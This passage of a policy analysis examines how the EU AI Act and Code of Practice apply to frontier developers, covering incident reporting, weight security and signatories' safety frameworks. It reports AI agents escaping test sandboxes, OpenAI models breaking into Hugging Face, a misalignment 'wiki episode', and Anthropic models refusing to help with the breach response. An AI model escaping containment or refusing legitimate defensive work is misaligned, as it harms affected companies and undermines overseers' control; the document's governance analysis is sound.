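Bot Mutiny cites Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping during tests. Putting a system into service means using it for its intended purpose for the first time, so he considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules.

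The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception does not help the Commission much. The Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, for instance to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI did not send its models to Hugging Face for such a test.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

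The comparison fits the likely purpose of the exemption better than its wording. Lawmakers presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside the laboratory, and the Act would be much less useful if a developer could escape responsibility for an attack by calling it a failed experiment. But the text of the exemption refers to the activity, and an activity does not stop being a test because it goes badly. A court could sympathise with the Commission and still find that lawmakers had not given the Commission the power.

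Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company uses internally and never sells may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume they don't. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model.

Recital 97 of the Act gives this argument some support. It excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when people's rights are not affected. This implies that some internal uses might be covered. For example, if a company uses a model to write much of the code for its next commercial model, a regulator could argue that this use is essential to providing the company's products.

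This argument is stronger for a model that a company uses in its daily work than for one it is only testing. It also relies on a recital, which helps interpret the law but does not create duties by itself.

The exemption is weaker still for a model already on the market, because its provider must track and report serious incidents even when running further tests on the model. Whether an incident involving several models must be reported may therefore depend on which model did what. Investigators may struggle to establish that, which is one reason GovAI wants better ways to trace an agent's actions to a particular model and rules on which data developers must preserve.

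Signatories have also made commitments that go beyond the disputed scope of the Act. The Code's first recital states that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Their frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. Another recital states that signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A signatory that refused to report an escape because the model was unreleased would be complying with the literal text of the Act but disregarding much of the Code it had signed.

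The AI Office could object to that, but it can fine companies only for breaches of the Act. GovAI recommends that lawmakers explicitly extend mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would be better than a long dispute over whether an escaped agent has been put into service. It would also cover the period when the known escapes at both companies happened.

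OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office instead of using the exemption to withhold it. It could do so without conceding that the exemption didn't apply, because the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September, it said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published one on 16 September. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework for speeding up incident reports, and says OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment at the same time.

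The framework could fill an important gap, because misalignment can be worrying long before it causes a harm that the Act recognises. The Next Web had argued that the key question was whether OpenAI would set a threshold for incidents that cause no damage. Without one, staff might find an episode like the wiki and have no clear instruction to report it.

In the public statements that the press quoted, OpenAI did not cite the Act or the Code as a reason for the framework. It presented the problem as a lack of common industry standards and called for more transparency. The timing also suggests that something other than EU rules prompted the framework. OpenAI promised it two days before Regnier warned about incident reports, while outside researchers and Reuters were exposing the wiki episode. It published the framework five days after the RubyGems revelations and a few days after the heads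 of several leading labs agreed to strengthen their safety efforts.

EU pressure may still have contributed, although embarrassment over the wiki is enough to explain why OpenAI acted when it did. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office before it promised the framework, and a Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission was in contact with leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. OpenAI would also have had to improve its internal reporting to meet the Code's deadlines reliably, since it could not notify a regulator within five days if its own staff took weeks to pass on the information.

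## Protecting model weights from theft

Commitment 6 of the Code is about preventing the theft of model weights. If weights are stolen, the company must report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written about securing their weights before July 2025. The Code is more specific than their public policies were and stricter about insiders, but it does not clearly require protection against state-backed hackers. The clearest change since July 2025 is in Google DeepMind's written framework.

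### What a thief could do with the weights

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are just a large file. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can filter their requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot recall the copy. The thief may also be able to remove any safeguards trained into the model, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* points out. Most of a developer's other protections therefore depend on keeping the weights secret.

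Theft could also spread the ability to build better models. Google DeepMind (2025) warned in the previous version of its framework that someone with unrestricted access to a model that speeds up AI research could use it to develop more powerful models.

### The attackers a company must plan for

Measure 6.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

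The commitment applies from training until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. Protections can start lighter and become stricter as the model becomes more capable.

The commitment exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing them. As downloadable models improve, more of a company's older models will become exempt. But the commitment does not specify how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at a particular task, such as finding security flaws.

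Without the draft's SL3 minimum, two signatories with similar models can plan for different attackers. A company can still choose SL3, and an example framework from METR includes it. Each signatory must explain in its Model Report how its protections meet its security goal and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's.

### The measures in the appendix

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives in five groups, with at least one specific measure for each objective:

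- General security: multi-factor authentication, filters for suspicious emails, rules on portable drives and regular software updates.
- Stored weights: a register of every device and location that holds a copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, strong encryption, and restricted access to data centres.
- Access to weights in use: approval for each person and program that needs access, a check of those approvals at least every six months, security reviews of the software involved, and limits on how fast data can leave.
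- Insiders: background checks on people who have or might get access to the weights, training in how to spot insider threats, sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampering with training data.
- Testing the defences: frequent simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity, and a security team that responds to alerts.

The limit on outgoing data is useful because the weights are so large. If they took up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team far longer to notice.

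Sandboxes are a less certain defence, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026.

A signatory can replace any of the listed measures with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code specifies a type of chip for storing encryption keys, and a company that stores its keys elsewhere must explain in its Model Report how its method still prevents unauthorised access to the weights. This flexibility is sensible because companies' systems differ and specific security advice goes out of date. But the AI Office needs staff who can judge whether a substitute is adequate.

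Some measures are also conditional. A company must undergo regular security reviews by independent outsiders only if its own expertise is inadequate, and only "as appropriate".

### What developers had promised before the Code

RAND's security scale has five levels. Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, Level 3 cybercrime groups and insiders, and the top two levels increasingly determined state hackers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both referred to RAND's work in their policies.

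Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the most detailed security standard of the three companies. At its third safety level, Anthropic aimed for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It expected that roughly 5 to 10 percent of its staff would need to work on security or related tasks. The standard also covered software and hardware supply chains, traps for intruders, and independent testing by expert attackers. Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them well enough even with interim measures.

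Anthropic's standard required more than the Code on staffing, supply chains and independent testing. The Code is more specific about some technical measures, such as the register of copies of the weights. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic described its measures as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols.

The biggest difference concerned insiders. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The narrower promise took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the third level to a model.

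The Code requires background checks for people with access to model weights, so a signatory can hardly exclude insiders from the threats its security goal covers. Anthropic may have been guarding against insider theft regardless of the Code. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans to end permanent high-level access to weights and to require a colleague's approval for temporary access. It said many of its planned controls were already in place.

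In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's security Level 2 for models that crossed its weapons or cyber thresholds. It recommended Level 3 for a model that could substantially speed up AI research and Level 4 for one that could fully automate it. But it adopted only RAND's general principles, not the specific measures in RAND's report.

The Code requires more of Google DeepMind than the company's own framework does, because it specifies security measures and covers models with systemic risk that have not crossed any of the company's thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had not reached the weapons, cyber or AI research thresholds when the Institute compared the frameworks, so Google DeepMind's recommended security levels did not yet apply to it. But for models that automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommended a much higher level of security than the Code explicitly requires.

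OpenAI was the least specific in public. Its February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments reported "significant investments" in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights (OpenAI, 2025). According to the Institute, OpenAI's April Preparedness Framework gave only illustrative examples of security controls. The Code also requires OpenAI to specify the attackers and to adopt or replace each measure on a list.

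| Developer | Code asks for more | Roughly the same | Code asks for less | State-backed attackers in the developer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Insiders with access to weights; some technical measures | Protection against criminal hackers | Staffing, supply chains, independent testing | Only untargeted attacks, at the third level |
| Google DeepMind | Specific measures; models below its thresholds | Basic access controls | Security for models that automate AI research | Only at the highest AI research threshold |
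| OpenAI | Specifying attackers; a set list of measures | A general aim of protecting unreleased weights | Independent security audits for "High" models | No attackers named in its 2026 public framework |

### State-backed attackers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind put off serious protection against theft by states until future models. Anthropic's third security level covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that specifically targeted the company. Its fourth level was meant to stop theft by states.

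Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that a model at the third level would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This is persuasive for a model that can help an amateur make a known weapon, because a state with its own weapons programme would learn little from it. It is much less persuasive for a model that can find unknown security flaws, because state hackers highly value such flaws.

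Google DeepMind acknowledged that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It still recommended only Level 2 security, arguing that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and that tighter security would slow innovation. That trade-off may be reasonable, but it depends on defenders fixing their systems before the thief attacks them.

Another objection to requiring more is practical. Anthropic doubted that it could, on its own, make its models highly robust against misuse by states. A rule that no company could meet would make weights safer only if it led governments to help.

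The Code does not list states among the attackers that signatories must defend against, but "other expected threat actors" could easily include them. Some state seems likely to try to steal a model with Critical cyber capabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the AI Office could reasonably object to a security goal that ignored states. It is not publicly known whether any signatory's goal includes them.

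### What has changed since August 2025

Google DeepMind revised the security text of its framework twice. Version 3.0, published ten weeks after the Code, refers to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is almost exactly the title of one part of the Code's appendix. The corresponding passage in version 2.0 did not contain this phrase.

The second revision, in April 2026, was more substantial. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) replaced Level 2 with "Security Level 2+" for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that Measure 6.1 names. Its example safeguards include background checks, checks for tampering with training data, sandboxes and simulated attacks, all of which are also in the Code's appendix.

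The Code probably influenced these changes, because developers' wording and the attackers they aim to stop are so similar to the Code's. California's frontier AI law may also have influenced them, since developers describe how they protect weights in the frameworks they publish under it.

It is less clear that Google's actual security improved. Google DeepMind writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and it describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls". The new level may therefore partly describe protections that Google already had. The framework only recommends this level, although *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls it a commitment to a higher standard. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The Code has no such exception,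 so a signatory must meet its own security goal even if its competitors have weaker security.

OpenAI's public text also moved closer to the Code. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 groups protections under four headings that closely follow four of the appendix's five parts. It describes encryption, approval by more than one person, limits on the rate of access, staff screening and sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI's February 2025 update disclosed much less. However, the framework doesn't date the protections, so some or all of them may predate the Code.

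OpenAI also reports in the framework that it has ISO 27001 certification, which covers how an organisation manages information security, and undergoes regular SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of time. It says its programme aligns with three related ISO standards on cloud security and privacy.

OpenAI's security certification and audits are weak evidence that the Code changed anything. OpenAI doesn't say when it obtained the certification or began the audits, and companies often get both because business customers ask for them. Both also cover information security in general, so they don't show that OpenAI could stop a particular kind of attacker from stealing its weights. OpenAI's public framework doesn't specify which attackers it aims to stop or a RAND security level. The full version that the AI Office receives should at least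 specify the attackers.

Anthropic's best-documented improvement came before the Code. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic limited outgoing traffic to make the weights harder to steal when it applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework covers weight protection, but the company described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has since strengthened its security because of the Code.

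## Signatories that had weak safety frameworks or none

The Code could improve safety practices more at developers with weak frameworks or none than at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had detailed policies when they signed it. If the Code helps those weaker developers most, the effect should be visible at the French developer Mistral AI and at xAI. In July 2025, Mistral had no known public framework for severe risks, and xAI had an unfinished draft.

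xAI has since written a framework that follows the Code closely, but along the way it dropped the only numerical limits it had set for itself. Mistral has published some safety test results but does not appear to have published a framework. It may not have needed one under the Code until October 2026.

### Which signatories the safety chapter covers

The safety chapter does not yet apply to most signatories, including LINAGORA and Pleias, but it does apply to xAI. CSET listed xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, among the models above the Act's computing threshold, along with GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

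Mistral is a harder case. Its legal site gives Large 3, released in December 2025, and three versions of Medium 3 the label "General Purpose AI Model", without adding "with systemic risk". Outsiders cannot easily check these labels. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scored the company zero on disclosure of the computing power, hardware and energy used for Medium 3.

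A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter the model uses. Mistral says Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for any one token, so it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Large 4, released in October 2026, uses 49 billion parameters at a time and would have needed about 34 trillion tokens. Both training runs would be long but not implausible.

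The hardware also suggests that Large 3 could be below the threshold, as its label implies, and that Large 4 is probably above it. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would have taken a little over three months to reach the threshold. The 3,800 newer chips used for Large 4 would have taken about a month.

### Mistral before and after signing

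Mistral was one of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Cohere but not Mistral. Cohere's inclusion suggests that a company much smaller than Google could publish a framework.

Outside evidence on Mistral's safeguards before the Code was mixed. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, a security company, reported that two Mistral models were far more likely than OpenAI's to produce child sexual exploitation content and also did badly on chemical weapons. Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* reported that the testers hid instructions in image files. But MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, a benchmark result for a different model, rated that model's overall safety in French "Very Good".

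These results are compatible because MLCommons tested a model with a filter on its answers. They are also weak evidence about severe risk. Both tests measured how often a model produces harmful content, but a safety framework has to address how much a capable model could help someone who gets past its safeguards.

Mistral has published more on safety since signing. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images for harmful content. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that the model outperforms others up to seven times its size. Other companies can download it, so it may improve their products.

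Large 4 is a better indication of how Mistral handles a powerful model. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a public preview and announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is a sensible way to release an open model, since Mistral could still decide not to release the weights.

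However, testers who started on the day of the preview had only 17 working days before the weights came out on 29 October. Mistral also kept training the model during that time, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Unless Mistral kept sending the testers new versions, they were testing a weaker model than the one people can now download.

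If the safety chapter covers Large 4, most of the tests should have come earlier. A public preview probably counts as putting the model on the market, so Mistral would have needed to complete a full risk assessment before 6 October and reassess the risks before releasing the improved weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if they carry systemic risk.

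Mistral published one relevant safety figure, reporting that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on three standard tests, the highest rate it measured for any open model. The figure is less reassuring because anyone can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing, and Mistral can't take it back. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, presents the inability to revoke access as an advantage, saying that once the weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

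Many customers would agree with him. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's models refused to help with much of the response to the attack, and Hugging Face's team switched to an open Chinese model. An open European model would have been just as useful to them.

Mistral also has a reasonable argument that Large 4 adds little to the existing risk. The model scores 51 percent on an index of cyber skills, but two open Chinese models score 56 and 57 percent in Mistral's own chart, so attackers could already download something at least as good. The Code lets a company take other models into account when it estimates risk, so this argument might well satisfy the AI Office.

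But the argument works only while Mistral is behind. The company says the model is improving rapidly, with "no signs of saturation", and it wants to lead the field. A published framework would specify which capabilities would lead Mistral to keep a future model's weights private. Mistral may have given the AI Office such a document in confidence, but the public has seen no such commitment.

The Code may have contributed to Mistral's outside testing and its refusal figures, but there is little evidence that it did. Mistral sells Large 4 to cyber defenders, who would want both even without the Code.

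### xAI's framework

xAI's starting point is easier to establish because the company published its work in progress. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, several thresholds were still placeholders. For a test of practical virology, the draft gave the limit as "X%" and suggested 15 percent as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields, and the best AI models already scored 35.4 percent.

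xAI then missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May. In July, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) was among the outlets that covered the omission. The final Risk Management Framework is dated 20 August 2025, a few weeks after xAI signed the safety chapter. xAI's first model card appeared at about the same time, when Grok 4 had been available for more than a month.

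#### The August 2025 version

xAI (2025) published a framework in August that covered malicious use and loss of control. It focused on catastrophes that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The most concrete part covered biological and chemical weapons. With help from SecureBio, RAND and others, xAI had identified five steps in making such a weapon, including planning an attack, getting around export controls and carrying out the laboratory work. Filters monitored conversations for these narrow subjects and blocked answers about them. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse, because the models had proved less capable than a human professional in outside tests.

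xAI's framework still included the virology test but no longer set a limit for it. xAI set limits on only two things, how often a model answered restricted questions about biology and chemistry and how often it lied under pressure.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that xAI did not seem to be thinking seriously about catastrophes. It mainly criticized the framework's limit on lying, arguing that MASK, the test behind that limit, has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

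This criticism is mostly right. A model could easily pass MASK and still break out of a sandbox, as other companies' models did a year later. AI Lab Watch also found the safeguards against misuse disappointing, though it gives them less weight. But blocking specific steps in making a weapon is a real protection, and more specific than much of what other companies had published.

The Code probably had little influence on the August version of xAI's framework, which does not mention the Code or cover manipulation risks and keeps the draft's general approach. xAI was also six months late with the framework it had promised in Seoul and had just had a month of bad press over Grok 4. The delay and the bad press are enough to explain the timing.

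#### The June 2026 version

xAI (2025) reissued the document as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025, the day before California's frontier AI law took effect. Much of the introduction was unchanged from the August version.

The influence of the Code is unmistakable in the next version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could impose fines. In its footnotes, xAI (2026) credits the Code for its terminology and for its choice of four main risks. Compared with the August 2025 version, the new framework:

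- adds harmful manipulation as a main risk;
- promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and lists events that may trigger smaller ones;
- promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to leave a safety margin;
- extends the company's security goal to insiders and state-sponsored attackers, where the earlier text had mentioned only "a motivated non-state actor";
- promises to send incident reports to the authorities within the legal deadlines.

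The security goal goes beyond what the Code explicitly requires. In August 2025, xAI wrote that the benefits of a model might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. It now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, as Measure 4.2 requires.

But the new framework is less specific about how xAI will judge risk. xAI removed both numerical limits from the sections on weapons, loss of control and risk acceptance. It also removed the names of the tests and the list of five steps towards a weapon. xAI now says it uses "a set of benchmarks" and reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't define the tiers. That same summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

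Some passages follow the Code's wording so closely that they describe what any signatory must do and reveal little about xAI. One example is a long list of ways to gather information about a risk, from web searches to "lay interviews". The document also has two sections numbered 2.3, which suggests that xAI did not check it carefully.

xAI may have put the missing details in the version it gave the AI Office. The Code requires measurable tiers, so the confidential version should contain them. The public can now check less than it could in August 2025, when anyone with access to Grok could run MASK and compare the result with xAI's limit.

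#### Evidence about Grok itself

There is little public evidence on whether xAI's handling of severe risks has changed. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, assessed a different kind of safety. It rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) and criticised the chatbot's poor age checks and failing content moderation.

Neither problem falls under the Code's four mandatory risks. But in its August 2025 framework, xAI had cited monitoring Grok's public conversations on X as a way to spot problems and respond rapidly. Common Sense Media's testing included Grok's account on X, and the findings are a reason to doubt that this monitoring worked as well as xAI suggested.

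### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft both published frameworks in February 2025, before the Code and in time for the deadline set in Seoul. METR includes both in its comparison.

Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks both covered weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon's also covered automated AI research, and Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy. Neither framework had a category for harmful manipulation, so the Code required both companies to extend their frameworks, as it required OpenAI and Anthropic to do.

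Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Code has changed at either company. Both also sell access to models made by other developers, who have the main duties for those models under Article 55. The two companies' own frameworks were new, but neither company started from nothing, so they are a weaker test of the Code's effect than Mistral or xAI.

### Allowances for smaller companies

The Code makes some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Under the safety chapter, these companies:

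- may put less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary;
- may ask the AI Office for support or resources to help them meet some of the rules on external evaluators and outside researchers;
- should have simplified ways to comply, according to one of the Code's recitals.

Small companies still have to write a framework, test for the four risks and report serious incidents. That is reasonable, since a stolen or misused model is no less dangerous when its developer has only 200 staff. But the Code does not specify how much detail a small company may leave out of its Model Report, so the AI Office will have to decide case by case.

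Few companies are likely to need these allowances. Training a model above the threshold is expensive, and companies that can afford it often have large revenues or staffs. Mistral is the most likely exception, but it has grown quickly and it isn't clear whether it still qualifies.

Smaller signatories can also learn from the larger ones. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Finding out how Google or Anthropic interprets a vague measure may help a company without a large compliance department more than being allowed to write a shorter report would.

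### Whether a minimum standard helps those furthest behind

| Developer | In July 2025 | First safety framework after signing | Visible change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No known public framework | None known | Safety classifier; outside testing and published refusal rates for Large 4 |
| xAI | Draft framework with blank thresholds; no safety report for Grok 4 | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Four risks covered and more procedures promised; numerical limits removed |
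| Amazon | Framework from February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Framework from February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |

The case for a minimum standard is that it requires the most from the companies that have done the least. Public pressure tends to work on companies that care about their reputation for safety, while a legal duty also applies to those that don't. xAI ignored its own deadline for three months. Its June 2026 framework supports the case for a legal minimum, because it includes a risk category, an assessment schedule and a reporting promise that the company had not adopted voluntarily.

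The main objection is that writing a framework is easy. Using a template such as METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company could produce a framework that looks compliant within a week, without running any additional tests. xAI's framework shows that this worry is realistic, since it became more complete but less informative.

But even a thin document can help a regulator. Before June 2026, xAI could have released a model with worrying test results and cited its own statement about benefits outweighing risks. Now it would have to tell the AI Office which risk tier the model was in and why it had found those risks acceptable. If xAI had not defined any tiers, the Office would have straightforward grounds for complaint.

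Mistral's case shows a different weakness, which is that the minimum standard depends on computing power. Mistral trains its models with much less of it than its American competitors. Large 4 solves 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 security competition problems that xAI once used to test Grok. If Mistral had reached that score with slightly less computation, the safety chapter would not have applied to Large 4 unless the Commission designated it. As training becomes more efficient, more developers will be able to build capable models below the threshold, and the Commission will have to identify them one at a time.

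## What Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show about the burden

Mistral and xAI had little or no safety policy of their own when they signed, so the lack of an established policy did not stop companies from signing. Meta, which had already published a framework with thresholds and written threat scenarios, refused to sign.

Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the Code is a real burden. The AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. If the Code asked only for what developers already did, signing would have no downside and would make dealing with the AI Office easier. Since Meta still refused, it presumably expected the Code to require more than that.

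The inference is sound but limited, because Meta was choosing between the Code and the cheapest other way to satisfy the Act, not between the Code and its existing practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the Code would cost a company €20 million a year and an acceptable alternative would cost €15 million. The company would refuse to sign in order to save €5 million, even though complying with the Act would still cost it €15 million. If the alternative cost €25 million, the company would sign, even though the Code would be just as burdensome as before.

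A signature also has costs and benefits unrelated to safety work. It can affect lawsuits, lobbying and a company's standing with governments.

### What Meta objected to

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign it. In the statement, which Euronews (2025) quoted, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His two reasons for refusing were that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

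The second reason is partly true, because the Code's rules on independent testers, cybersecurity breaches and access for outside researchers go further than the Act clearly requires. But "far beyond" is an exaggeration, since the Act's duties are so broad that much of the Code can be read as an interpretation of them.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. The Code leaves terms like "appropriate" and "state of the art" open to argument, but a company that refuses to sign still has to provide "adequate" cybersecurity and evaluate its models by state-of-the-art methods, with even less guidance on what those words mean. Refusing removes only the uncertainty about commitments that go beyond the law.

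Kaplan's quoted remarks name no particular measure, so they do not show whether Meta minded the safety chapter, the copyright chapter or both.

### xAI signed the chapter it was least prepared for

xAI was more specific. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the safety chapter because it "supports AI safety". It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

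On paper this is an odd choice. The safety chapter is the longest of the three, and xAI was still working from a draft framework with blank thresholds. The copyright chapter is short. As the law firm BCLP summarises it, a signatory should:

- keep a copyright policy;
- collect only works it can lawfully access when it crawls the web;
- respect notices in which rights holders opt out;
- take proportionate steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and forbid infringing uses in its terms;
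- give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

The copyright chapter contains only a few commitments, but they affect what a company may train on, and rights holders have both the motive and the means to catch a company breaking them. Under the safety chapter, a company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and sends most of the evidence to the AI Office in confidence. A developer could easily conclude that the safety chapter, though longer, would be less of a burden.

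xAI's choice is therefore decent evidence that xAI expected the safety chapter to cost it less than the other two. It is poor evidence that the chapter is cheap to follow properly. xAI took until June 2026 to adopt the Code's terms in its framework, and nobody could fine it in the meantime. Elon Musk has also warned about AI risk for years, so refusing a chapter on safety would have been embarrassing.

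xAI's partial signature shows that a company could sign one chapter and leave the rest. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only problem, and it has had well over a year to do so.

### Reservations among the companies that signed

Google signed despite some complaints. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried about slower approvals, the exposure of trade secrets and "departures from EU copyright law" (Euronews, 2025). He also granted that the final text came closer than earlier versions to supporting Europe's economic goals.

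The complaints about approvals and trade secrets could apply to the safety chapter. The Code doesn't give the AI Office the power to approve models, so Walker presumably meant the time that testing and paperwork would add before a release. The worry about trade secrets is easier to understand, because a Model Report has to outline a company's plans for the next six months. The Office receives that outline in confidence, but a leak would harm the company.

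In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker hoped that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools, and stressed that quick deployment was important. Google had a reason to play up the burden, because it was still trying to influence how the Commission would apply the text, but it judged the burden worth bearing.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Microsoft seems to have given more weight to a good relationship with the regulator than to the wording of any one measure.

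### Other reasons to refuse

Several explanations for Meta's refusal have little to do with the cost of safety work.

Copyright litigation alone does not seem to explain Meta's refusal to sign. In July 2025 Meta was defending a US lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated copies of their books, so a promise to use only lawfully accessible works would have been awkward. But authors had also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies signed all three chapters.

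Meta was then the leading American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Parts of the safety chapter are harder for such a company to follow, because it cannot recall a model or monitor how people use it once the weights are public. Its judgement that the risk is acceptable therefore has to cover every later use.

This may have influenced Meta in 2025, but it explains less each year. Twelve days after the refusal, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter quoted by the Future of Life Institute that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta did not release the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* described this change of strategy as a significant loss for developers. Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Mistral signed the Code and continued to release open models.

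*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had opened a smaller model with 30 billion parameters but had not decided whether to open Muse Wonder, its October 2026 flagship. That decision makes almost no difference to Meta's safety duties under the Act, although Constantin treats it as settling what the Act requires of Meta. The exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk, and Muse Wonder is very likely one of them. Meta trained it at a gigawatt-scale data centre. If the site has half a million chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed, it could reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk in about 14 hours.

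When Google announced that it would sign the code, Brussels was resisting pressure from industry and the US government to delay enforcement, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). Meta might have rejected the code to please Washington, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with the same government and signed.

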